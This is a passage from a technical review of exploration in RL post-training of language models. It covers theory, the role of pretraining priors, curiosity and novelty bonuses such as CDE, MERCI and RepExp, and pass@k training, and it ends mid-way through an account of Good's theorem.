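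In mathematics RLVR, most of the compute goes to generating an answer, and comparing it with the known one takes almost none. Reducing the number of reward queries therefore helps little. It would help much more if each reward required a human expert or a slow proof checker.

Nobody knows how to optimise XPO's objective efficiently, even for linear-softmax policies. Foster and colleagues prove more generally that an algorithm cannot run in polynomial time if it explores only with linear-softmax policies, returns one of them at the end and needs few reward queries. This holds even if the running time may grow polynomially with C and exp(Rmax/β). The limit also applies to algorithms that add bonuses to the training objective, because these bonuses influence exploration only through the policy parameters θ.

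Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, gets around the limit by doing extra work at inference time, when it samples answers:

1. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model. It asks for rewards only when the difference between the two answers' features is unlike the differences it has already collected.
2. It fits a linear model that predicts rewards from features.
3. It draws more answers from the base model and accepts or rejects each one at random, with a higher chance of acceptance when the predicted reward is higher. Where it has too little data to trust a prediction, it ignores the prediction.
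4. It asks for the reward of an accepted answer and of an ordinary one, refits the model and returns to step 3.

The filter in step 3 produces a distribution over answers that may not match any setting of θ, so the limit on linear-softmax policies does not apply. The number of reward queries no longer depends on C, but the number of samples grows in proportion to C, as the lower bound requires.

However, the final policy also works by filtering samples from the base model, so a single answer can take roughly C samples. In the example above with β = 0.05, that could be on the order of 10,000. RLVR aims for a model that gets the answer in one attempt, and SpannerSampling does not produce such a model.

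### Answers the base model almost never gives

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a method closer to the one that trains reasoning models. In their setup, each question has exactly one correct answer, N tokens long, with k options for each token. Training again changes only a linear layer, and a margin γ separates the right token from the alternatives. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a variant of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about

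(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. An α of one in 10,000 is therefore manageable. If the base model does no better than chance, α is k^−N, and with 10 options and 20 tokens 1/α is 10^20.

Going beyond what the base model supports can provably require resources exponential in N. In the worst case, no other algorithm that learns only whether the whole answer is right can avoid this. In simulations, the average error fell and then levelled off, and the success rate stayed near zero on questions where the base model's success rate was near zero at the start.

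Rewards for intermediate steps remove the exponential growth in queries. If the learner can check after each token whether the answer is still correct, the number of queries grows only linearly with N, and at worst linearly with k. In the example, N × k is 200 instead of 10^20, not counting the factor for the margin. Foster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Under extra assumptions, exploring token by token replaces C with a coefficient for single tokens. Partial credit probably helped in a similar way in the Manufactoria puzzles.

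Real problems are often easier than these worst cases. They usually have many acceptable solutions, and training on simpler questions can make the model more likely to answer a harder one. But the theory suggests that training won't solve some questions unless researchers change the base model or the reward.

### Habits and formats from earlier training

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, one way to reach 32 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical PPO training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

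Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues prepared Llama differently before the same reinforcement learning.

| Llama's preparation | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Countdown examples that include backtracking | Similar to Qwen or better |
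| Examples with all four habits but only wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Examples with empty reasoning, or placeholder text of matching length | About 30–35% |
| 8.3 million tokens of mathematics text rich in the habits | Similar to Qwen |
| 8.3 million tokens of mathematics text with few of the habits | Little improvement |

Llama could not have learned the solutions from the wrong answers, but it did learn a way of looking for them. A base model can therefore replace search by trying and checking several combinations within one rollout, as well as by making correct answers likely. A rollout that tries ten combinations and checks each of them does much the same work as ten rollouts that try one combination each.

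Gandhi and colleagues call these habits necessary, which is a little strong given that Llama still reached 30% without them. Countdown also suits the habits unusually well, because the game mostly consists of trying combinations and checking them. Different habits may matter in other tasks. Even within Countdown, when Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

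Reinforcement learning also tends to settle on one of the styles the model learned in pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on general mathematics text and various mixtures of worked problems. The solutions had recognisable formats, with code in two different styles in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary language in OpenMathInstruct2. The researchers then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K questions and tracked which format each answer used.

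A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within its first pass through the training questions. Its accuracy rose fastest at the same time. In most experiments training settled on the format that was most accurate to begin with, even if another format was more common. One small model, for example, had seen TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. It began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and moved to TinyGSM. But there were exceptions:

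- Another small model had seen OpenMathInstruct1 eight times. It began with similar proportions, and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, but it moved to OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with lower accuracy.
- A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets moved to ordinary language, although this was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM answers were more accurate.

The pretrained model can already produce several answer formats, but neither a format's initial frequency nor its initial accuracy reliably predicts which one will dominate after training. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model kept some answers in a second format, and final accuracy was similar.

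The pretraining mixture had a much larger effect on MATH-500 scores than reinforcement learning did. These are single-attempt scores for the 1-billion-parameter models:

| Worked problems in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three sets | 33.4% | 43.8% |

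Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM raised the starting score by almost 29 points and doubled the gain from reinforcement learning, from about five points to about ten. This comparison favours pretraining because OpenMathInstruct2 includes problems modelled on the benchmark's training questions.

### How much pretraining is enough

Reinforcement learning starts to help on easy problems after little pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and ran GRPO on copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone matched the usual sequence of supervised training on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

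The earliest results are fragile. They come from the best of four random seeds, according to an earlier web version, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026). Between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some seeds barely improved on test questions, although their training rewards looked much like those of the successful seeds. Even 4 billion tokens of this text is not a weak prior, since about a fifth of it, or about 800 million tokens, was mathematics.

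On the harder MATH problems, GRPO alone helped less and did not catch up with supervised training. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They pretrained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same text. It began with higher accuracy, but reinforcement learning did not improve it by more than it had improved the smaller model.
- They kept the smaller model and added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning. The gain from reinforcement learning became much larger, and GRPO alone now matched supervised training.

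Model size and relevant knowledge can therefore have different effects. The bigger model was better at the start, while the extra mathematics made later training more productive. (Pass@32 also rose when GRPO came directly after pretraining, but it fell slightly when supervised training came in between.)

Drawing more samples per question did not have the same benefit. The web version compares groups of 5 rollouts with groups of 64, and both reached similar peak accuracy. On questions that the base model had answered correctly at most 8 times in 64, the small groups reached that accuracy with less computation. This makes sense if the total number of samples matters more than the number per question.

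### Known skills in new combinations

A model may know every step of a solution and still never produce the whole. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can close that gap. They wrote 25 functions that transform text, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16 so that a model could not guess what they did. The experiment had two stages:

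1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned each function separately. The researchers showed it the definitions, collected its correct solutions and fine-tuned it on them with the definitions removed.
2. The model practised on problems that used some of the functions, without seeing any definitions. The test problems combined the other functions.

The second stage came in several versions, which all started from the same model.

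| Practice in the second stage | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to about 15%. On three-function problems, the starting model ignored the combination in more than half its answers. After training on pairs, it never did, and most of its remaining mistakes came from getting an individual function wrong.

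The skill carried over to Countdown. A model that had learned basic Countdown arithmetic, but had practised combining only text functions, solved 35% of three-number puzzles. Without that practice, it solved about 17%. A model that had the practice but had not learned Countdown arithmetic solved none.

The starting model in Yuan and colleagues' experiments could already solve most two-function problems when given enough attempts, so this may not be a way around the base model's limits. Training could reinforce those successes, and what the model learned then helped with longer combinations.

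*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows what happens when complete solutions are missing. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Each problem required two to four operations and included both kinds. Qu prepared three small models differently, tested each on 150 new problems with 64 attempts per problem, and then trained each with 150 GRPO updates. The table gives single-attempt accuracy before and after GRPO, averaged over three seeds.

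| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 19.2% → 86.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| First only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.5% → 39.9% | 0.1% → 23.4% |

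In the second row, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly when asked for it alone, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. GRPO then did not improve the two Qwen models, but 100 examples combining the operations were enough to make it work.

Very rare successes were enough for Gemma to gain a lot from GRPO. Its training logs show that, before GRPO, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training questions at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, that is about one success in 21,000 samples. Gemma seems to be an exception because it had solved no test questions in 64 attempts each. Whether training can start depends on whether the model solves any training questions, which test results may not show.

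The last row shows that GRPO could succeed even when models had not mastered the parts, as Qu measured mastery. These models almost never performed the second operation correctly by itself, but they sometimes used it correctly within a full solution, and GRPO built on those successes. Success on whole solutions predicted the outcome of training better than success on the parts did, so Qu does not claim that measuring the parts improves the prediction.

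Results from other experiments differ on how much reinforcement learning helps models combine skills, partly because the models practised different things. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that required two at once. Yuan and colleagues saw the same failure after practice on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practising individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practising combined tasks does improve the individual skills.

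*Select and Improve* (2026) used combined problems with three to five parts for reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose substantially if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples, and did not rise otherwise. The paper describes this as in tension with the result from Yuan and colleagues. Qu's experiment suggests that the results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started with two-part problems, while problems with three to five parts were too long for a model without that fine-tuning ever to solve.

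Studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning can extend a skill to longer combinations. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) trained models to write programs for visual puzzles. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples that the model could not solve by a shortcut taught it to combine functions, and reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to longer combinations. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports the opposite for a small model that rewrote strings of symbols. With a reward only for the final answer, the model learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples.

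### Yao's case for priors

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in the essay "The Second Half" (April 2025) that priors are important in reinforcement learning generally. Yao divides reinforcement learning into an algorithm, an environment and a prior. For decades, researchers worked mostly on algorithms and gave little thought to the prior. Their agents mastered individual games but could not carry the skill over to new tasks. Language pretraining supplied the prior, and reasoning in text let agents apply it to unfamiliar situations. With both in place, Yao argues, the algorithm mattered least of the three.

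Reasoning in text should make random search harder, because it adds endless actions that earn no reward by themselves. Yao attributes its success to pretraining, which has already given the model a sense of which thoughts are useful. The Countdown experiments support this, since Llama improved as much as Qwen after being trained on examples of useful reasoning habits, even when the answers in those examples were wrong.

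Several other results also favour Yao. Training Llama on 8.3 million tokens of suitable text roughly doubled its final score on Countdown, with the same algorithm and task. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the choice of pretraining data changed MATH-500 scores far more than reinforcement learning did. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports similar results for agents that shop on a simulated website, carry out household tasks in a text world and answer questions by searching. Before reinforcement learning, some agents only imitated experts, while others also learned to predict the results of actions or to reflect on their own choices. After identical reinforcement learning, the agents with the additional training still scored higher in every environment, although their lead had narrowed in some and grown in others.

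The evidence is weaker for the claim that algorithms hardly matter. When Yuan and colleagues kept the prior and the practice problems the same, reinforcement learning scored 64% on two-function problems and fine-tuning on correct solutions scored 15%. The choice of practice problems mattered just as much. With the same algorithm and prior, a model that practised only single functions gained almost no skill at longer combinations. Most of the studies that favour priors compare no algorithms beyond PPO and GRPO, which are closely related. They show that a good prior can matter more than the choice between those two, which is a narrower claim than Yao's.

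"Prior" also covers several things, and a model can have one without the others. Qu's Qwen models had a nearly perfect prior over the individual operations and learned nothing from GRPO. Gemma had the same mastery of the operations but also produced a complete solution about once every 20,000 samples, and it went from solving none of the test problems to almost half.

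## What happens when curiosity bonuses are added

The best-known published recipes for RLVR don't use curiosity bonuses. DeepSeek-R1 has none, and none of DAPO's changes to GRPO rewards novelty. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) treats GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO as methods that reward only correctness, and says that strong novelty incentives have had limited success. The companies with the strongest models disclose little about their reward functions, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use such bonuses.

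Researchers have adapted most of the Atari-era bonuses to language models. The results are mixed and depend heavily on how a method measures novelty and which answers can earn the bonus.

### Four measures of novelty

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for surprising itself. An answer of T tokens gets the score

B = −(1/T) Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability that the policy gave each token when it wrote the answer. B is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. If the typical token had a probability of 0.8, the answer scores 0.22, and at 0.6 it scores 0.51. The reward becomes

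total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the surprise score, and ω is a weight that usually shrinks during training. The cap |r|/κ keeps the bonus from turning a wrong answer's negative reward into a positive one.

A second version of CDE, for PPO, bases its bonus on the network that predicts the reward. Dai and colleagues give this network up to 16 output heads, train each on its own random share of the data, and add a bonus where the heads disagree. Disagreement should be largest where the network has had little training data. In their runs, disagreement fell steadily during training and was higher on new problems than on training problems, much like a count-based bonus.

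Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Navigate the Unknown*, adapt random network distillation in a method called IMAGINE. A tiny network with fixed random weights turns each complete answer into a number, and a second network learns to reproduce it. The bonus is

(prediction − target)² / running standard deviation of the errors

Scoring every token separately severely hurt performance. All answers have a hundredth token but few have a six-hundredth, so the predictor trained mostly on short openings, and long answers looked novel just because they were long.

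MERCI, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Count Counts*, estimates how often the model has been in a similar position before. It does this with random coin flips:

1. Each time the model reaches a position in an answer, the procedure draws 20 random values, each +1 or −1.
2. A second copy of the language model, with a small extra network on top, learns to predict those values from the position.
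3. Since nothing predicts a coin flip, the best possible output is the average of all the flips drawn for that position so far. After n visits, the average square of the output is about 1/n.

A position visited once therefore scores 1, one visited four times scores about 0.25, and one visited a hundred times scores about 0.01. MERCI keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and drops isolated ones. It can also exclude code blocks, repetition and rare characters that the model writes only to collect the bonus. It then adds up the remaining scores, divides by the answer's length and takes the square root. The need for this filtering suggests that a model can easily exploit a reward for unusual text.

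RepExp, from Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compares the answers in a group with one another. It uses the model's hidden states, which are the numbers inside the network that represent the text it is processing. For each answer, RepExp averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens, compresses the result to 32 numbers (128 for AIME) and subtracts the group's average. If h is the resulting list for one answer, then

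M = λI + Σ hhᵀ, summed over the group

bonus = hᵀM⁻¹h

reward = correctness + β × bonus

The matrix M records the directions in which the group's answers spread out, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. An answer gets a large bonus if it points in a direction that few others share. The bonus lies between 0 and 1. Tuyls and colleagues set β to 0.01.

### A RepExp bonus by hand

Suppose a group has four answers, RepExp reduces each to two numbers, and λ is 1. The squares of the first numbers add up to 12, the squares of the second numbers add up to 2, and the cross terms cancel. Adding λ to each sum gives a matrix M with 13 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An answer's bonus is its first number squared divided by 13, plus its second number squared divided by 3.

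| Answer | h | Bonus | Advantage if only B is wrong | Advantage if all four are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 0.41 | +0.578 | +0.06 |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.41 | −1.732 | +0.06 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.08 | +0.570 | −1.47 |
| D | (−3, 0) | 0.69 | +0.584 | +1.35 |

D differs most from the others and gets the largest bonus. If B is wrong, the bonus hardly matters, because plain GRPO would give each of the three right answers an advantage of 0.577 anyway.

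If all four answers are right, their advantages depend only on the bonus. The correctness rewards cancel, and GRPO divides the remaining bonus differences by their standard deviation, so the advantages are the same whether β is 0.01 or 1. Training then lowers the probability of C almost as much as it would for a wrong answer, only because C is typical. Gao and colleagues avoid this by adding their bonus after GRPO has computed the advantages, so the bonus can never lower an answer's advantage.

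During training, RepExp computes its bonus without using earlier groups, so an answer that the model has written thousands of times still earns a high bonus if it differs from the others in its current group. A count-based bonus instead rewards answers that are new over the whole of training.

### Groups in which every answer is wrong

Plain GRPO learns nothing from a group of wrong answers, and most of the new bonuses do not change that.

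| Method | Answers that can earn the bonus | Effect when all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CDE (surprise version) | Right and wrong | Favours the least confident answers, if wrong answers score below zero |
| IMAGINE | Wrong only | Favours the least familiar answers |
| MERCI | Right and wrong | None |
| RepExp | Right and wrong, if the group has at least one right answer | None |

MERCI caps its bonus at a fixed fraction of the answer's original advantage, so the bonus is zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward. CDE's cap has the same effect if wrong answers score exactly zero. Tuyls and colleagues switched the bonus off for groups with no right answers because it hurt performance. Punjwani and Goldblum gave their bonus only to right answers. Giving it to all answers made training unstable because the model could get more reward by writing novel nonsense.

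Gao and colleagues instead give the bonus only to wrong answers, arguing that exploration should target the model's failures without disturbing its successes.

The disagreement is about whether unfamiliar failures bring an agent closer to success. In Montezuma's Revenge they often do, because an agent has to pass through new rooms to reach new rewards. An unfamiliar wrong proof isn't necessarily any closer to a right one. However, trying new combinations does eliminate possibilities in a puzzle such as Countdown, where IMAGINE had its largest gain.

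### Results against matched baselines

The table compares training with several different bonuses to the same training without one. One result is from *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which rewards a right answer for differing from earlier answers to the same question. It measures the difference with a separate model that turns texts into lists of numbers.

| Study and model | Baseline | One attempt | Several attempts |
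|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 48.2% → 50.6% | 41.9% → 48.5% (AIME 2024, k = 16) |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, four-number Countdown | GRPO | 38.7% → 47.4% | – |
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, four-number Countdown | DAPO | 46.9% → 49.2% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 40.5% → 42.2% | 65.8% → 67.4% (k = 8 to 256) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 42.2% → 44.9% | 66.9% → 69.0% (k = 8 to 256) |
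| Hu and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 47.1% → 51.1% | 66.4% → 70.6% (k = 16) |
| Punjwani and Goldblum, Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO | 45.6% → 45.1% | 74.6% → 74.4% (k = 64) |
| Punjwani and Goldblum, Qwen3-4B | DAPO | 62.6% → 62.2% | 81.1% → 80.8% (k = 64) |

Most of the gains from curiosity bonuses are a few percentage points. By comparison, the random network distillation bonus more than tripled the score on Montezuma's Revenge. On Countdown, DAPO without any bonus nearly matched GRPO with one, which shows how much the apparent gain from a bonus depends on the baseline.

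CDE's gain depends on how the bonus weight changes during training. With a constant weight, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without the bonus. It was 48.7% with a linear decline, 49.7% with a cosine-shaped decline, and 50.6% with a strong bonus that ended abruptly. Dai and colleagues compared these schedules on the same benchmarks they used for the headline result, so the best of the four results probably overstates the gain.

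As a side effect, the surprise bonus also kept the perplexity of right answers below that of wrong ones throughout training. Under plain GRPO, the two ended up with similar perplexity, which means the model was about as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. Among wrong answers, the bonus is smallest for the most confident ones, so training lowers their probability the most.

MERCI's most informative result is on writing database queries, where training had greatly reduced the model's coverage. On Spider, a benchmark it had not trained on, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with a pass@16 of 94.6%. GRPO lowered this to 82.9%, and GRPO with MERCI reached 85.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 74.7% with GRPO to 78.0% with GRPO and MERCI.

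### RepExp's evidence

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each method. On AIME 2024, the RepExp model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. Plain GRPO fell below the base model at large k, while RepExp kept or improved the base model's pass@k there and gave up a little at small k. This is the clearest case of a bonus preventing the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues measured. (Tuyls and colleagues used AIME 2024 both to pick the best checkpoint of each run and to test it, which flatters every method in the comparison.)

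They also argue that RepExp goes beyond sharpening. They sampled one answer to each MATH test question from each model and measured how likely the base model was to write it. GRPO's answers tended to be more likely than the base model's own, and RepExp's less likely. This is weak evidence of new abilities, and less convincing than the pass@k curves, because the comparison includes wrong answers and raising the temperature would also produce unlikely text.

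A separate experiment, without training, shows how the method depends on the model. The model wrote a pool of answers to each question, usually 6,400. RepExp then ordered them for checking, each time taking the answer least like those already chosen. In the example above, if it started with A, it would take D next, then B, then C.

For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this ordering improved the number of checks needed to find a right answer by over 50% on four tasks. The strongest models almost always benefited, while the weakest, such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, either didn't benefit or did worse than with random picks. The method also didn't help when the pool of answers was sampled at a high temperature, probably because incoherent answers look novel, a failure similar to the noisy TV problem.

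Choosing which candidates to check reduces the number of checks but not the amount of sampling, since the model must write the whole pool first, so the method is useful mainly where checking is expensive. Tuyls and colleagues tested it on protein design, where a real check needs laboratory work, using two predicted quality scores as a substitute. Random selection took 240 checks on average to find a plausible protein, and RepExp took 7. This pattern matches the theory of Foster and colleagues, in which exploration reduces the number of reward queries but not the number of samples.

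### Why one bonus helped and another hurt

Hu and colleagues gained four points by adding a novelty bonus for correct answers when training Qwen3-1.7B. Punjwani and Goldblum added a similar bonus to the same model's training, using random network distillation on the model's hidden states, and lost half a point. They also tested Qwen3-4B and a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, and all three models scored slightly lower with the bonus at every k from 1 to 64.

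Several differences could explain this. Hu and colleagues compare each answer with earlier answers to the same question and add the bonus after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, while Punjwani and Goldblum add theirs to the raw reward. Punjwani and Goldblum's baseline was also stronger. In their setup, which allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, plain GRPO brought the model to 47.8% on AIME 2024, while the same model scored 31.7% with Hu and colleagues' novelty bonus. A bonus may help more when the baseline is weaker.

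Punjwani and Goldblum blame the place where the bonus enters training. A reward for correct mathematics covers only a small part of what a language model knows, so nothing in the training repairs damage elsewhere. Their bonus did lower scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions to below the base model's level, though only modestly. Their solution, Exploration-Distillation, keeps the exploring in a separate copy of the model:

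1. Train one copy, the explorer, with the novelty bonus for right answers.
2. Collect the explorer's right answers, discard repetitive or overlong ones, and keep the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. Fine-tune a second copy, the student, on these answers, then train it with DAPO and no bonus.

The explorer and the student together get 300 updates, the same number as the DAPO baseline. On Qwen3-4B, the student reached 64.7% with one attempt and 84.5% with 64 attempts, compared with 62.6% and 81.1% for DAPO. Spreading the 300 updates over several rounds raised the student's scores to 66.5% and 87.6%. DAPO with four times as many updates reached only 63.6% and 82.8%.

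The filter and the student's own reinforcement learning both seem to matter. On Qwen3-1.7B, leaving out either one put the student's AIME 2024 score slightly below DAPO's. It is harder to tell how much the novelty bonus contributes, because the published tables do not include a run of the same procedure with the explorer's bonus set to zero. Part of the gain could come from fine-tuning on short, correct answers and then continuing with reinforcement learning.

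### Rewarding variety without curiosity

The unlikeliness reward from *Rewarding the Unlikely* ranks the answers in a group by how likely the policy was to write them and gives a larger reward to correct answers that were unlikely. This counteracts training's tendency to reinforce the most common of several good strategies. It differs from CDE's surprise bonus mainly in giving no reward to wrong answers.

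Tuyls and colleagues compared RepExp with unlikeliness rewards. On AIME 2024, unlikeliness rewards were slightly better up to 64 attempts, and RepExp was better beyond that. Across the three benchmarks, RepExp matched the unlikeliness model's pass@256 with between a quarter and half as many attempts. However, they tested the unlikeliness reward without the other changes its inventors had combined with it, including a strong penalty for drift meant to protect pass@k, so the comparison is fair to the two reward formulas but not to the original method as a whole.

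Training on pass@k itself changes the goal, so that a set of k attempts succeeds if any one of them is right. Variety can then pay off with no reward for novelty at all. Suppose a model cannot tell two kinds of question apart, and method A works on 60% of them while method B works on the other 40%. If it uses A with probability q, its chance of success in two attempts is

0.6 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.4 × [1 − q²]

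With one attempt, the best policy is always to use A, which succeeds 60% of the time. With two attempts, the best choice is q = 0.6, which succeeds 76% of the time, while always using A still gives 60%. However, choosing q = 0.6 lowers accuracy on a single attempt to 52%.

Pass@k training also shifts effort towards hard problems. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, a small improvement in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 8, this factor is 0.06 when p is 50% and 5.6 when p is 5%. But a problem still provides no training signal if all the attempts fail. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) extends this work to the best score among k attempts, and its survey of exploration methods lists pass@k training separately from novelty bonuses.

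A bonus based on outcome counts depends only on the model's final answers, and it shrinks as the model repeats an answer to the same question. If it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the count, for example, an answer given 100 times gets a tenth of the bonus that a new one gets. Tuyls and colleagues point out that this suits only tasks with a small set of possible outcomes. It could work for AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, but not for proofs or programs. On tasks like AIME, it has an advantage over measures of style, because two differently worded solutions that reach the same wrong number count as the same failure.

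Hu and colleagues' full method includes a remedy for failed groups that is almost the opposite of curiosity. It selects the partial solution with the lowest average entropy and has the model continue from it in a later batch. Among 600 partial solutions to hard problems, those with lower entropy were more likely to succeed eventually, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). On its own, the remedy raised average accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered pass@16 by 1.2. Together with the novelty bonus, it raised average accuracy by 4.9 points and pass@16 by 6.8 over GRPO, so it seems to need a varied set of partial solutions to choose from.

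Variety can also come from changing the task reward over time. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write fiction, where no program can check correctness. The original model judged pairs of stories against a list of criteria that grew by one every 100 steps. This preserved more output entropy than a fixed list, and training kept improving the stories for more than 1,000 steps. People preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's 70.5% of the time.

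### Limits of the evidence

All the training experiments with novelty bonuses used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and nearly all tested them on mathematics or number puzzles. AIME has only 30 problems, so solving a few more raises the score substantially. Gao and colleagues report a 22% improvement on AIME 2024, which is a rise from 9 to 11 problems. MERCI's pass@256 gain over GRPO on AIME 2025, from 50% to 60%, is three problems.

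Extra computation could explain some of the gains. RepExp took about 37% longer per training step than GRPO on MATH, although using the current policy's hidden states would avoid this overhead. IMAGINE added between 2% and 20% to GRPO's training time, and MERCI needs a second copy of the language model. CDE's surprise score adds almost no computation. In Punjwani and Goldblum's experiments, training plain DAPO for four times as many updates raised single-attempt accuracy by 1.1 to 1.7 points, not far below several of the gains from bonuses.

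These bonuses also measure the model's own text rather than the world. Zhang and colleagues argue that this may be appropriate for mathematics, because each new token is simply added to the existing text, which leaves nothing to learn about how the environment responds. The only unknown is which texts earn a reward, and they use a text's novelty as a stand-in for uncertainty about its reward. This argument doesn't apply to agents that search or run experiments. Their bonus also doesn't meet the strict definition of curiosity, which requires an agent to improve its predictions of an environment.

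In the search experiments described earlier, Zhai and colleagues also tested a bonus that added 0.1 to the reward when a rollout retrieved a set of documents that no other rollout in the batch had retrieved. The task reward without the bonus produced the larger gain in problems solved. But the run with the bonus stopped at step 700 of 1,000, so it may have missed a late gain. The plain run's pass@64 on dependent searches rose from 78% to 81% in its last 150 steps. Retrieving an unusual set of documents is also only a rough sign of learning something, since irrelevant documents count too.

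### How much the bonuses depend on the prior

The results give some support to the view that curiosity bonuses are useful for language models in their own right, rather than working only by drawing on what pretraining has already supplied. Several bonuses improved on matched baselines, and RepExp and MERCI kept or recovered coverage that plain training lost. Training can narrow even a strong prior, and a reward for variety can counteract that narrowing.

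But these methods still depend heavily on the pretrained prior. CDE uses the model's own probabilities, and RepExp and MERCI use representations that the model learned in pretraining. Poor representations can make a bonus useless. When Dai and colleagues tried to count similar answers by sorting text embeddings into cells, most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts were little help in identifying new reasoning. RepExp's failure with weak models also suggests that bonuses need good representations.

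IMAGINE is a partial exception, since its two networks are tiny and have no pretrained knowledge. Novelty can therefore be measured without the prior, but the answers being scored still come from it, because a bonus can only reward answers that the policy samples.

In IMAGINE, the curiosity bonus made little difference to the model with the weakest prior, which almost never succeeded without it. On an easier version of Countdown, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.3% with GRPO alone and 1.1% with the bonus. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.3% and 67.1% with GRPO alone, and the bonus added 4 to 5 points to each.

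## Information-seeking that task reward alone produces

A curiosity bonus rewards novelty directly. An agent rewarded only for the task can still have a reason to seek information, because what it learns early can help it get more reward later. That reason disappears if the agent has no later choices, forgets what it learned or fails to act on it.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that will use it well. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, put the result as advice: make any free and relevant observation before choosing what to do. The proof compares two quantities:

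value of choosing now = the highest expected payoff of any act

value of looking first = Σ P(result) × the highest expected payoff of any act, given that result

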